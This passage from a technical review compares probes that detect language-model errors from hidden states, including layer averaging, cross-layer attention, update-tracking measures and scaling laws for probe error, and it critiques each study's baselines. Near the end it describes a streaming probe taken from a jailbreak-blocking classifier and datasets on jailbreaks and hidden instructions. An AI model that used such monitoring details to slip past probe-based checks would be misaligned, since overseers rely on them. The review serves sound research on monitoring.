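With five layers and r = 0.9, the variance is s²(0.9 + 0.1/5), or 0.92s². With r = 0.5, it is s²(0.5 + 0.5/5), or 0.60s². Adding layers shrinks only the second term. The variance can't fall below 0.9s² in the first case or 0.5s² in the second, because all the layers share that part of the variation.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, use a standard formula that converts such figures into AUROC when scores follow a bell curve:

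AUROC = Φ(g/√(2v))

Here g is the gap between the average scores of wrong and right answers, v is the variance within each group, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If each layer alone has an AUROC of 0.85, averaging the scores from five layers raises it to about 0.86 when r = 0.9 and about 0.91 when r = 0.5.

Neighbouring layers are likely to be near the first case. Their hidden states differ by only one update, so the probes use much the same information. The probes also learn from the same labels, including the wrong ones. If one probe misclassifies an answer, the other usually will too.

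Layers further apart may make more varied mistakes, but some of them are also worse at detecting errors. Suppose two layers have the same variance, and the gap is g₁ at the better layer and g₂ at the other. Averaging the two beats the better layer alone only if

g₂/g₁ > √(2(1 + r)) − 1

With r = 0.9, the weaker layer's gap must be at least 95% as large as the better layer's for a plain average of the two to do no worse than the better layer alone. With r = 0.5, 73% is enough. So including early layers that contain little information about errors can make a plain average worse.

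### The mean-difference direction

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) first examines what the probe at each layer detects, then combines several probes. The probes read the hidden state at the last token in the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The paired statements came from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; the dialogue part of HaluEval; and FaithDial, which concerns whether a reply is faithful to a supplied text.

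For each model and dataset, Lee and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for true statements from the average for false ones. The simplest probe scores a statement by how far its hidden state lies along the resulting direction. They compared this probe with others that use more of the hidden state, all on the best layer.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean-difference direction only | 0.834 |
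| Mean-difference direction and four others | 0.891 |
| Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no regularisation | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, strong regularisation | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the mean-difference direction | 0.499 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that this one direction dominates the signal. It captures most of the above-chance performance, even though it accounts for less than 3% of the total variation in the hidden states. But their final row is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the direction makes the two groups' averages identical in the training data, and the best logistic regression then gives every statement the same score. A linear probe would therefore fail even if the direction held only some of the information.

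The rest of the hidden state also matters considerably. The simplest probe misorders 16.6% of pairs of a false and a true statement, while the regularised one misorders 4.8%. Much of the improvement seems to come from accounting for how the numbers in the hidden state vary together. Linear discriminant analysis adjusts the mean-difference direction for this, so it can use numbers that don't predict errors by themselves to cancel noise in numbers that do. Estimating how thousands of numbers vary together is difficult with a few thousand examples, so shrinkage stabilises the estimate by pulling it towards a simpler pattern. Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage closed about 73% of the gap between the simplest probe and the best one. A small neural network on the same layer never differed from the regularised probe by more than 0.002, in line with Wu and Wei's results.

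Several checks make a superficial explanation less likely. Response length gave an AUROC of at most 0.61. In a small test with Qwen, Lee and colleagues also shifted the hidden state at layer 18 along the direction while the model answered TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. They report that shifting away from errors raised accuracy and shifting toward errors lowered it, with a total range of 0.058, whereas random directions had no consistent effect.

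However, the direction does not mark falsehood in every setting. Directions from two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories had a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with only about 0.12 for directions from different datasets. In a small test, the direction from paired statements did no better than chance on answers a model generated.

### LayerMix step by step

The best layer ranged from 12 to 14 in Llama, from 14 to 16 in Mistral, and was always 18 in Qwen. Nearby layers did almost as well. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed LayerMix, a layer ensemble.

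1. Run the model over the training statements once and save the hidden state at every layer.
2. At each layer, train a regularised logistic regression on four fifths of the training data and compute its AUROC on the other fifth. Repeat this for all five folds and average the results.
3. Keep the five layers with the highest averages.
4. Retrain a probe at each of those layers on all the training data.
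5. Score a new statement by averaging the five probabilities.

The table compares LayerMix with other ways of choosing layers, averaged over the three models.

| Layers used | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerMix, five layers | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Best single layer | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| Average of all layers | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
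| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |

LayerMix also beat the joint probe of Suresh and colleagues, which scored 0.928 on the same hidden states, but it beat the best single layer by only 0.002. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and say the main benefit is not having to know the best layer in advance.

That benefit is real compared with always reading the middle or last layer. But the second step of LayerMix already ranks the layers using only training data, so someone could keep just the top one. Lee and colleagues report the one-layer version and the best layer as a single result, so they don't show how much a layer picked this way would lose. It would probably lose little, because neighbouring layers are so close in quality. Someone with no labels for comparing layers could instead pick one using the intrinsic-dimension rule of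 Wang and colleagues.

The variance formula predicts such a small gain when layers are highly correlated. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, LayerMix chose five adjacent layers, 17 to 21. If these layers were equally good, a rise from 0.952 to 0.954 would imply a correlation of about 0.97 between their scores. The true correlation is probably somewhat lower, since the other four layers are slightly weaker than the best. Lee and colleagues also identified the best layer with hindsight, which slightly favours it.

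Selecting five layers for diversity did not help. It scored 0.944, the same as averaging all the layers. The number of layers also made little difference. Three layers scored 0.952, seven 0.953 and ten 0.952, so the advantage over a single layer appears with five layers and almost disappears with three, seven or ten.

The pattern held when Lee and colleagues extended the comparison to 25 models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. LayerMix matched or beat the best single layer in 72 of 75 combinations of model and dataset, but its advantage was never more than 0.008.

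Stronger regularisation raised scores more than averaging probes across layers did. On the instruction-tuned versions of the three models, the best single-layer probe scored 0.935 with the default penalty and 0.957 with one a thousand times stronger. LayerMix, which uses the stronger penalty, scored 0.960. Tuning the penalty only for the ensemble would have made the gain from the extra layers look like 0.025 instead of 0.003.

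### Averaging every layer

Guo and colleagues found larger gains from averaging. Their HalluTracer method places a probe at every layer and averages the probes' log-odds. It reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. They compared this method with a single-layer probe on six models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, using three sets of statements supplied in the prompt. For the single-layer baseline, they chose the layer that best separated true from false statements in the training data. They also tried a weighted sum, with weights learned from the same data. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

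| Statements | Chosen single layer | Learned weights, all layers | Plain average, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval 2.0 | 0.813 | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| True-False | 0.967 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| HELM | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.885 |
| All three | 0.875 | 0.896 | 0.897 |

The plain average beat the chosen layer in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.006 to 0.052. Unstable layer selection explains at most part of this gain. For Qwen2.5 7B on HELM, the chosen layer was different in each of the five training folds, but for Llama 3.1 8B it was the same in all five, and averaging still gained 0.032.

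Guo and colleagues' measurements suggest that their layers are less correlated than LayerMix's. The variance formula above, applied to a diagnostic they report, implies correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 between layers. These layers are far from independent, but averaging can remove much more variance from them than from neighbouring layers with a correlation of 0.97.

The input to each probe probably contributes to the difference. For HalluTracer, Guo and colleagues train a separate probe on each attention head in a layer and keep the best one, rather than using the whole hidden state. In Llama 2 7B, a head's output has 128 numbers, compared with 4,096 in the hidden state. Each layer computes its head outputs afresh, while the hidden state still contains what earlier layers added. A single head's output therefore carries less information and overlaps less with other layers, so combining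 probes across layers should help more.

When Guo and colleagues switched to full hidden states and kept the averaging, AUROC changed by at most 0.005 on two of the datasets and rose by 0.018 to 0.023 on HELM. But the single-layer baseline in the table still uses only one head, so the comparison doesn't show how much averaging would add to the best single probe on a full hidden state, which is the baseline that LayerMix barely beat.

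Spreading the layers out did help in Guo and colleagues' tests. With evenly spaced layers, AUROC was higher with eight layers than with two in all nine combinations tested, and using every layer did at least as well as using eight. Averaging all layers also beat averaging only the first half or the second half. But Lee and colleagues lost 0.010 by averaging all layers instead of the best five, mostly on TruthfulQA. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Guo and colleagues didn't compare their full average with an average of the best few layers.

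### Why learned weights added so little

In principle, the best weighted sum can't be worse than a plain average, since equal weights are one of its options. Guo and colleagues calculated how much better it could be. They define a score's signal-to-noise ratio as the gap between the averages for false and true statements, divided by the standard deviation within each group. R is the ratio for the best weighted sum divided by the ratio for the plain average:

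R² = χ² + (1 − t)²/(1 − θ)

The calculation separates the plain average from the differences between layers, such as a late layer scoring higher than an early one. χ compares the signal-to-noise ratio these differences could achieve alone with that of the plain average. The differences also partly predict the average. θ is the share of the average's variance that they predict, and t is the share of its gap.

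For Llama 2 7B on HaluEval 2.0, χ was 0.70, t was 0.46 and θ was 0.48. R² is therefore 0.48 + 0.54²/0.52, or about 1.04, and R is 1.02. If the differences had predicted none of the gap, R would have been 1.55. The differences between layers contain information about errors, but the average already includes most of it.

Even that 2% was an estimate from the training data. On new statements, the learned weights did slightly worse than the plain average in this case. Calculating the weights requires estimating how every layer varies with every other, which takes 528 quantities for a 32-layer model and 2,080 for a 64-layer one. When Guo and colleagues estimated the weights from one sixteenth of the training data, AUROC was 0.002 to 0.092 lower than with the plain average in all 18 combinations.

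Shrinkage removed most of that loss. With the full training data and the most favourable amount of shrinkage, learned weights beat the plain average by a mean of 0.002 and at most 0.008. These figures are slightly optimistic because Guo and colleagues chose the amount of shrinkage on the test folds. But they also appear to have learned the weights from the probes' scores on the statements used to train them, which may have put the learned weights at a disadvantage.

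Other ways of averaging made little difference. Replacing the mean with the median changed AUROC by at most 0.003, and averaging probabilities instead of log-odds changed it by at most 0.004.

### Checking values extracted into a database

A layer ensemble can also flag individual facts for review. *Relational Deep Dive* (Chao, Guan and colleagues, 2025) uses one in a system that turns documents into database tables. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads each passage and fills in values such as a hospital's name or the cost of a treatment. Errors here come from misreading the passage rather than from lacking the knowledge to answer.

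For each extracted value, Chao and colleagues take the hidden states of its tokens at a given layer and compute the mean and maximum of each dimension across those tokens. A small neural network for that layer then estimates whether the value is wrong. The training labels can come from people or from a group of stronger language models.

The simplest method takes a majority vote across the probes. A second method, conflict filtering, also flags a value when too many probes disagree with the majority. If 20 probes classify a value as correct and 12 classify it as wrong, the majority vote accepts it, but a filter that flags values with 10 or more disagreeing probes sends it for review. Conflict filtering catches more errors but also produces more false alarms.

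Chao and colleagues' main method, SCAPE, keeps the layers' scores separate. It treats them as the coordinates of a point, groups similar points from a labelled calibration set, and identifies which groups reliably indicate a correct or an incorrect value. It accepts a new value only if its scores fit a correct value and don't fit an error. An extended version adds a coordinate, the largest distance between any layer's score and the average score.

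In tests on text made from the Spider databases, 93.8% of values were right before any checking. After reviewers corrected the flagged values, accuracy rose to 99.1% with SCAPE and 99.3% with the extended version. The extra coordinate also cut the share of correct values sent for review from 6.3% to 3.8%. Across all datasets, both versions gave a better balance between accuracy and unnecessary reviews than conflict filtering did.

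Disagreement between layers was useful to Chao and colleagues, whereas Guo and colleagues gained at most 0.006 by adding measures of how scores changed across layers. The amount of data may explain the difference. Chao and colleagues trained their classifiers on only 50 values per query, so individual layers were probably less reliable. Their tests support this explanation, because the best setting gave disagreement more weight with a small calibration set than with a large one.

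SCAPE is also meant to guarantee that it flags a chosen share of errors, such as 85%. But the selection rule, as Chao and colleagues write it, counts all the calibration values, while their proof counts only the errors. If 6 of 100 calibration values are wrong, the rule could reach its 85% target by covering 85 correct values and none of the wrong ones. Every method in their comparison of combination rules reads several layers, so the results don't show whether one well-chosen layer would have flagged the same values.

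## Training one probe on many layers at once

A joint probe takes the layers' hidden states as input, rather than a score from each layer, so it can use one layer to cancel noise in another. But it has to learn many weights together from the same labels.

### Four designs

Joint probes differ mainly in what they do to the hidden states before classifying them. The table lists the main designs and their weight counts, excluding constants, for a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

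| Design | Input | Operation | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain joining | 32 hidden states | Multiply every number by its own weight and add up the results | Chance of an error | 131,072 |
| Projection, then joining | 32 hidden states | Shrink each layer to 128 numbers, then join them | Chance of an error | 528,384 |
| Attention across layers | 32 hidden states | Shrink each layer, then mix the layers in a small transformer | Chance of an error | About 1.1 million |
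| Measures of change | 32 numbers, one per layer | Pass them through a small neural network | Chance that the answer is right | 14,368 |

Plain joining is the linear joint probe from the opening section, and Wu and Wei's all-layer probe is of this type.

Projection multiplies each layer's hidden state by the same weight matrix to get 128 numbers per layer. A linear classifier then takes all 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers as input. This uses four times as many weights as plain joining, but if both steps are linear, it can't detect any patterns that plain joining can't. Plain joining uses one list of 4,096 weights per layer. Projection builds each of those 32 lists by mixing the 128 lists in its matrix, and 128 lists are more than enough to build any 32. Shrinking the layers is mainly useful when a transformer comes next, because it keeps the transformer small.

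Another option, which takes less computation, is to classify a weighted average of the layers' hidden states, with a learned weight for each layer. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) tried this on individual tokens in answers from Llama 2 7B. With a neural network as the classifier, the AUROC was 0.518, compared with 0.527 for a linear probe on the best single layer. With a recurrent network, which also takes in the surrounding tokens, it was 0.562, compared with 0.590 for a single layer. The learned layer weights stayed almost equal. The comparison favoured the single layer because the researchers picked it on the test set, and every score was so close to guessing that neither method had much signal.

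### How CLAP works

Suresh and colleagues designed cross-layer attention probing (CLAP) so that a layer's importance could vary between answers, whereas a linear joint probe keeps each layer's weights the same for every answer. CLAP scores an answer in five steps.

1. Save the hidden state at every layer when the model produces the token that ends its answer. For Llama 7B, this gives 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers.
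2. Multiply each vector by the same learned grid, which reduces it to 128 numbers.
3. Put a learned vector of 128 numbers, the summary token, in front of the other 32.
4. Pass the 33 vectors through a small transformer with one or two layers. Each vector collects information from the others, in proportions that depend on what they contain.
5. Apply a linear classifier to the summary token's final vector to get the chance of an error.

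Training fits the grid, the summary token, the transformer and the classifier together. The summary token might draw mostly on layer 15 for one answer and on layer 28 for another. That would help with errors that arise at different depths, but Suresh and colleagues left the role of each layer to future work, so it is unclear whether CLAP uses the layers this way.

The paper gives two very different sizes for CLAP. The version with two transformer layers has 15,000 weights in the text, for a language model with two billion parameters, but 1.1 million in a table, for Llama 7B. The size of the language model can't explain the gap. The grid alone needs 2,048 × 128 = 262,144 weights for the smaller model and 524,288 for Llama 7B, so the larger figure is the plausible one.

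### Gains over last-layer probes

Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on the models' own answers to TriviaQA, Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning). The main baselines, a linear probe and a neural network, read only the last layer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the question sets, for answers in which the model always chose the most likely next token.

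| Model | Linear, last layer | Neural, last layer | CLAP | CLAP's gain over the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.777 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.004 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.852 | 0.858 | 0.866 | 0.008 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.885 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.702 | 0.712 | 0.727 | 0.015 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.681 | 0.016 |

CLAP beat the last-layer probe on all five models, but the last layer is a weak choice for a single-layer probe. On models of about this size, Wu and Wei, and Lee and colleagues, improved a linear probe by more than twice CLAP's largest margin just by moving it from the last layer to the best one. The comparison is rough because the data differ, but a linear probe on a well-chosen layer might have matched or beaten CLAP.

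Two other baselines beat the multi-layer probe. On Gemma 2B, a linear probe on a single attention head scored 0.735. Suresh and colleagues chose that head using validation data, so this baseline, unlike the last-layer probes, could use the best depth. On Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy of the model's output scored 0.697 without a probe.

A smaller test in the appendix comes closer to a fair single-layer comparison. For Gemma 2B on TriviaQA, Suresh and colleagues trained probes at two places in each layer. Each probe read up to 20 tokens at one place. The probe that did best on validation data scored 0.777, while CLAP, trained on the same 2,000 answers, scored 0.763. An ensemble of all the token-reading probes scored 0.773. On familiar questions, reading more tokens at one depth was at least as useful as reading one token at every depth.

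When Suresh and colleagues also trained the probes on randomly sampled answers, and tested them on sampled answers, the gains were similar, from zero on Vicuna to 0.020 on Gemma. In this setting, how the training data was grouped mattered far more than the probe's design. When they put all the answers to a question in the same training batch instead of scattering them, the last-layer linear probe's score for Llama 7B rose from 0.775 to 0.888, and CLAP's rose from 0.813 to 0.899. Grouping the answers for only one of the probes would therefore have made the comparison badly misleading.

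Suresh and colleagues also used CLAP to decide when a model should try again. If CLAP flagged the first answer, the model produced another with DoLa, a method that chooses words by contrasting the last layer's predictions with those of earlier layers. If CLAP flagged the second answer too, the model abstained. Across three models and two question sets, the models abstained on 27% of questions and got 65.7% of the rest right, compared with 42.1% when they always gave their first answer.

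Replacing CLAP with a linear probe on the last layer preserves most of that improvement. The share of correct answers fell from 69.5% to 67.8% for Llama 7B and from 66.7% to 66.6% for Alpaca 7B, at similar rates of abstention.

### Joining the layers without attention

Suresh and colleagues tested what the attention step contributes by replacing it with simpler ways of combining the same layers. The table gives their AUROCs for Llama 7B, with the last-layer linear probe added for comparison.

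| Probe | Weights | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last layer only | 4,096 | 0.820 | 0.859 |
| Largest value of each number across layers, then linear | 4,096 | 0.774 | 0.829 |
| Projection to 128 numbers, then joining | 528,000 | 0.827 | 0.870 |
| Joining at full size | 16.9 million | 0.831 | 0.871 |
| CLAP, one transformer layer | 862,000 | 0.818 | 0.858 |
| CLAP, two transformer layers | 1.1 million | 0.820 | 0.866 |

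Projection and joining used half as many weights as CLAP and did slightly better on both question sets. On TriviaQA, CLAP only tied with the last-layer probe. The evidence for using attention therefore comes from unfamiliar questions, where CLAP did better than joining in some tests.

The size of the projection made almost no difference, as expected from the argument about the 128 lists. Suresh and colleagues describe the version with 16.9 million weights as having no projection, but that number matches a full 4,096-by-4,096 matrix plus 131,072 classifier weights. If its steps are all linear, this version can compute exactly what plain joining can compute with 131,072 weights.

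Taking the largest value across layers did much worse than using the last layer alone. It discards which layer each value came from, so the classifier can't compare layers. Joining the layers keeps that information, but it gained only 0.007 and 0.011 over the last layer.

### The re-test on paired statements

Lee and colleagues trained CLAP with its official code on the same stored hidden states as LayerMix, their average of five linear probes. LayerMix outperformed CLAP in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with a mean AUROC of 0.954 against 0.928. CLAP still outperformed a linear probe on the last layer, as in the original results, but did worse than one on the middle layer. These are the averages for each dataset.

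| Dataset | Statements | CLAP | LayerMix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 4,135 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.046 |
| FaithDial | 5,848 | 0.935 | 0.957 | 0.022 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 20,000 | 0.953 | 0.962 | 0.009 |

The gap is smaller on larger datasets. Overfitting by CLAP, which has about a million weights, could explain this, but three datasets that also differ in content aren't enough to establish it.

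CLAP also had less training data than LayerMix. Lee and colleagues used three folds for CLAP and five for the linear probes, so CLAP trained on two thirds of the statements and LayerMix on four fifths. On TruthfulQA, CLAP trained on about 2,760 statements and LayerMix on about 3,310. The difference is probably too small to explain the whole gap, but a smaller training set hurts CLAP more than it would hurt LayerMix because CLAP has more weights.

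Regularisation could matter more. Lee and colleagues tuned the penalty on LayerMix's logistic regression but don't describe a similar search for CLAP. Without any penalty, their logistic regression on the best single layer scored 0.928, the same as CLAP. The re-test shows that well-regularised linear probes beat CLAP trained with its own code, but it doesn't show that attention across layers is inherently worse than averaging.

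The training objective may differ from the original too. Lee and colleagues say the official code adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together the internal vectors of answers with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. Suresh and colleagues' paper describes only the ordinary logistic loss.

The two studies also differed in their test items. Suresh and colleagues designed CLAP for a model's own answers, while the re-test used paired statements. Lee and colleagues say they tested CLAP outside its intended use and don't dispute its published results. The re-test can't show whether LayerMix would also win on generated answers, particularly since the direction that Lee and colleagues' probes rely on failed to transfer to such answers in a small trial. But CLAP's own ablation did use generated answers, and attention also added nothing there on familiar questions.

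Plain joining did even worse than CLAP in Lee and colleagues' tests. They joined the hidden states from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model and trained a logistic regression on the result. This joint probe had an AUROC of 0.870, while probes on the individual layers had scored 0.910, 0.941 and 0.934. A joint probe can give two of its layers weights of zero, so it should have been able to come close to 0.941. Overfitting could plausibly cause some loss, but 0.071 is surprisingly large for a probe with the same strong penalty. The loss also seems inconsistent with Suresh and colleagues' finding that joining 32 layers helped slightly.

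### Tracking the updates between layers

Some probes use only a measure of how each hidden state changes. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares the direction of each layer's update with the tokens the layer attends to. If the two match, the paper attributes the update mainly to attention. If not, it attributes more of the update to the feed-forward part, which retrieves stored knowledge.

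To compute the score for one token at one layer, they first average the attention scores over all heads and convert them into shares that add up to 1. They then subtract the token's previous hidden state from its new one to get the update, and measure how far the update points towards the hidden state of each token in the text:

pⱼ = Δx·xⱼ/‖xⱼ‖

Here Δx is the update, xⱼ is the hidden state of token j and ‖xⱼ‖ is its length. They also convert these values into shares. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares, computed over the 20 tokens with the most attention. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

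Suppose there are only three tokens, with attention shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the update has the same shares, the score is 0. If the update's shares are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the two sets average to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the score is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.4) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4), or about 0.37.

Averaging over the answer's tokens leaves one number per layer. The ICR Probe, a neural network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units, uses these numbers to estimate the chance that the answer is right. It has fewer than 16,000 weights even for Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which reads a single layer and has about 110,000 weights. Each cell below gives the ICR Probe's AUROC, then the single-layer classifier's.

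| Model | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.844, 0.810 | 0.814, 0.718 | 0.841, 0.819 | 0.800, 0.775 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.800, 0.780 | 0.746, 0.693 | 0.792, 0.775 | 0.768, 0.823 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.760, 0.724 | 0.763, 0.711 | 0.798, 0.770 | 0.733, 0.765 |

The ICR Probe scored higher in 10 of the 12 cases, and its average lead over all 12 was 0.025. It scored lower in the other two, both on TriviaQA, where the models had to answer from memory without supporting text. Self-knowledge errors mostly occur when models answer from memory, so those two losses matter more here than the wins on SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension.

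The single-layer baseline could probably have been stronger. Zhang and colleagues don't say how they chose its layer. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the same type of classifier scored 0.033 lower than a well-regularised linear probe on the best layer, a gap larger than the ICR Probe's average lead.

Zhang and colleagues' other tests suggest that combining layers is useful for this measure. For Qwen on HaluEval, the score at the best single layer had an AUROC of 0.769, while the probe using every layer reached 0.800. For Gemma, leaving out the middle third of the layers lowered the AUROC most on three of the four datasets, including a drop from 0.841 to 0.742 on HotpotQA. On HaluEval, leaving out the last third lowered it most. Part of the benefit comes from the classifier, though, since a version with one hidden layer scored only 0.641 on TriviaQA with Gemma.

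On paired statements, Lee and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.952 for a single-layer linear probe and 0.578 for the ICR Probe. Other measures of change across layers also scored below the linear probe: 0.810 for the differences between adjacent hidden states, 0.798 for ratios of length and similarities of direction between adjacent layers, and 0.773 for a few numbers describing the curve of the hidden state's length over depth. The ICR Probe was again used outside its intended setting, but the overall pattern makes sense because a handful of summary numbers can't preserve most of what the hidden state contains.

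### Lyapunov Probes

Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, start from the idea that errors cluster where a small change in the input would change the answer. The name comes from Aleksandr Lyapunov's theory of stability. Their probe takes the hidden states of an early, a middle and a late layer, and a number δ that measures how much the input has changed. A small transformer relates the three layers to one another, and a neural network then estimates the chance that the model can answer correctly.

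To produce training examples, Luan and colleagues replace words, insert random tokens or add noise to the hidden states. They set δ to 1 minus the cosine similarity between the original and altered hidden states, so δ is 0 for unaltered text. The training loss has two parts:

loss = logistic loss at δ = 0 + λ × max(0, ∂V/∂δ)

V is the probe's confidence, and ∂V/∂δ is how fast it rises as δ increases. The second part penalises the probe whenever more disturbance would make it more confident. λ sets the weight of that penalty and increases gradually after an initial stage of ordinary training.

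Luan and colleagues report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, instead of AUROC. Precision is the share of items selected by the detector that are positive, and recall is the share of all positive items that it selects. Random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of positive items in the dataset, so a score well above chance on one dataset may be no better than chance on another.

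Across four language models and four question sets, training one probe on many layers gave a reported average improvement of 6.2% over a standard probe. The gains in the paper's table average 2.3 points out of 100. The largest were on TriviaQA, ranging from 2.3 points for Falcon 7B to 7.6 for Llama 3 8B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, every gain was below 1 point.

On TriviaQA, the paper reports that using three layers beat the best single layer by 1.8 to 4.8 points. A separate table shows a loss of 1.9 to 5.8 points when the probe is restricted to one layer. The paper doesn't explain why these ranges differ, but the two comparisons may have used different layers.

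The paper also doesn't give the size or design of the single-layer probes, so we can't confirm that they had the same capacity as the full probe. Even an identical transformer would receive only one layer's vector, so its attention step would have nothing to compare. It is also unclear whether the single-layer probes were trained with the same altered examples and stability penalty. Removing that penalty from the full probe lowered its score by 3.0 to 5.3 points, so training the single-layer probes without it could account for the entire gain.

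Extra capacity alone may not be the explanation. Aiersilan found that replacing a linear probe with a neural network at the same layer changed AUROC by at most 0.01 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Luan and colleagues describe only training and validation sets. If they used the validation data to choose layers or settings, that selection would also have inflated their scores somewhat.

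### Five probes on the same stored hidden states

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues trained five probes on the same data in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026). In April 2026 they released hidden states from Llama 2 7B for answers to SQuAD v2, a set of questions paired with passages that may not contain the answer. For each answer they stored 32 layers at up to 96 tokens, or about 12.6 million numbers. A judge model, Mistral 7B, labelled an answer as an error if the passage didn't support it. The errors therefore reflect failure to follow the passage, or to report that it lacks the answer, more than failure of memory.

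| Probe | Cross-validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all layers and tokens, then a neural network | 0.756 | 0.744 |
| Average over tokens, a small network at each layer, then add the outputs | 0.800 | 0.807 |
| One transformer over every layer and token together | 0.852 | 0.849 |
| A transformer over the tokens of each layer, then another over the layers | 0.849 | 0.858 |
| Attention over the layers at each token, then a transformer over tokens | 0.828 | 0.829 |

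The test set had 5,000 answers not used in training. The top two probes ranked in one order in cross-validation and the opposite order on the test set, so neither is clearly better. In a separate benchmark, each of the five probes took less than 7 milliseconds per answer, while the model took 4.3 seconds to write one.

When Salehmohamed and colleagues kept the layers separate instead of averaging them, the test AUROC rose by 0.063. They averaged the tokens in both cases. This suggests that merging layers into one vector loses useful information, as does Suresh and colleagues' test of taking the largest value across layers. But it doesn't show that several layers are better than one, because Salehmohamed and colleagues didn't train a single-layer probe.

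Some of the gap may also come from tuning. The simplest probe had an AUROC of 0.953 on its training data, far above its test score of 0.744. The probe with separate transformers for tokens and layers had 0.895 on its training data, much closer to its test score of 0.858. The simplest probe was overfitting badly, and a stronger penalty or earlier stopping might have helped it. The paper doesn't report the number of weights in each probe, which would help compare their capacities.

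The transformers' further gain of up to 0.051 could come from relating tokens rather than layers. The two simpler probes weight every token equally, while the transformers can concentrate on the few words where the answer goes wrong. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) found that learning which prompt tokens to attend to beat a linear probe by up to 0.231. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), which reads one layer of a second model, averaging over the response's tokens beat reading a single token by at least 0.070. To separate the two effects, Salehmohamed and colleagues would need to train the same token transformer on one well-chosen layer.

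## Labels, overfitting and running cost

A joint probe has many more weights than a single-layer probe, so it should need more labels to benefit from its extra layers. Wu and Wei measured how many by training both kinds of probe on up to a million labelled examples. Both kinds take very little compute to run compared with the language model itself, so labelling is usually the larger expense.

### Two probes, 20 models and ten label counts

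Wu and Wei used 20 base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. Seven belong to the Qwen2.5 family and range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The other 13 belong to the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and OLMo 3 families. For each model, they trained probes with ten different numbers of labels, from 32 to a million, and repeated each run with three random draws of training data. Besides the Truth dataset of paired statements, they built five datasets on sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks, and instructions hidden in data that a model reads. The figures below are for the Truth dataset unless stated otherwise.

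The single-layer probe is a logistic regression on the last token. The all-layer probe follows a design by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a system for blocking jailbreaks. This probe scores a text in four steps.

1. At each token, divide every layer's hidden state by the typical size of its numbers, so that no layer dominates.
2. Join the hidden states and apply one linear formula, which gives a score for that token.
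3. Update a running average, made up of 2/17 of the new score and 15/17 of the previous average.
4. Take the highest running average from the 16th token onwards as the score for the whole text.

This is called a streaming probe because a monitor can run these steps while the model is still writing. The running average makes the probe less sensitive to one odd token. For example, a token that scores 8 after a run of zeros raises the average by only 0.94.

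### A law for probe error

With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error (1 − AUROC) fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 for the largest. A power law fits the seven sizes closely:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in the language model, in billions. A is the error at one billion parameters, and α determines how fast the error falls as N grows. For Qwen2.5, A is 0.147 and α is 0.216, so doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.216), or 0.86. Wu and Wei call E(N) the floor because the error approaches it as the number of labels grows.

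With fewer labels, the error lies between the floor and 0.5, which is guessing:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B/(B + D√N)

D is the number of labels, and B determines how many the probe needs. With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. The error has fallen halfway from 0.5 to its floor when D equals B/√N, so probes on larger models need fewer labels. For Qwen2.5, B is 3,427.

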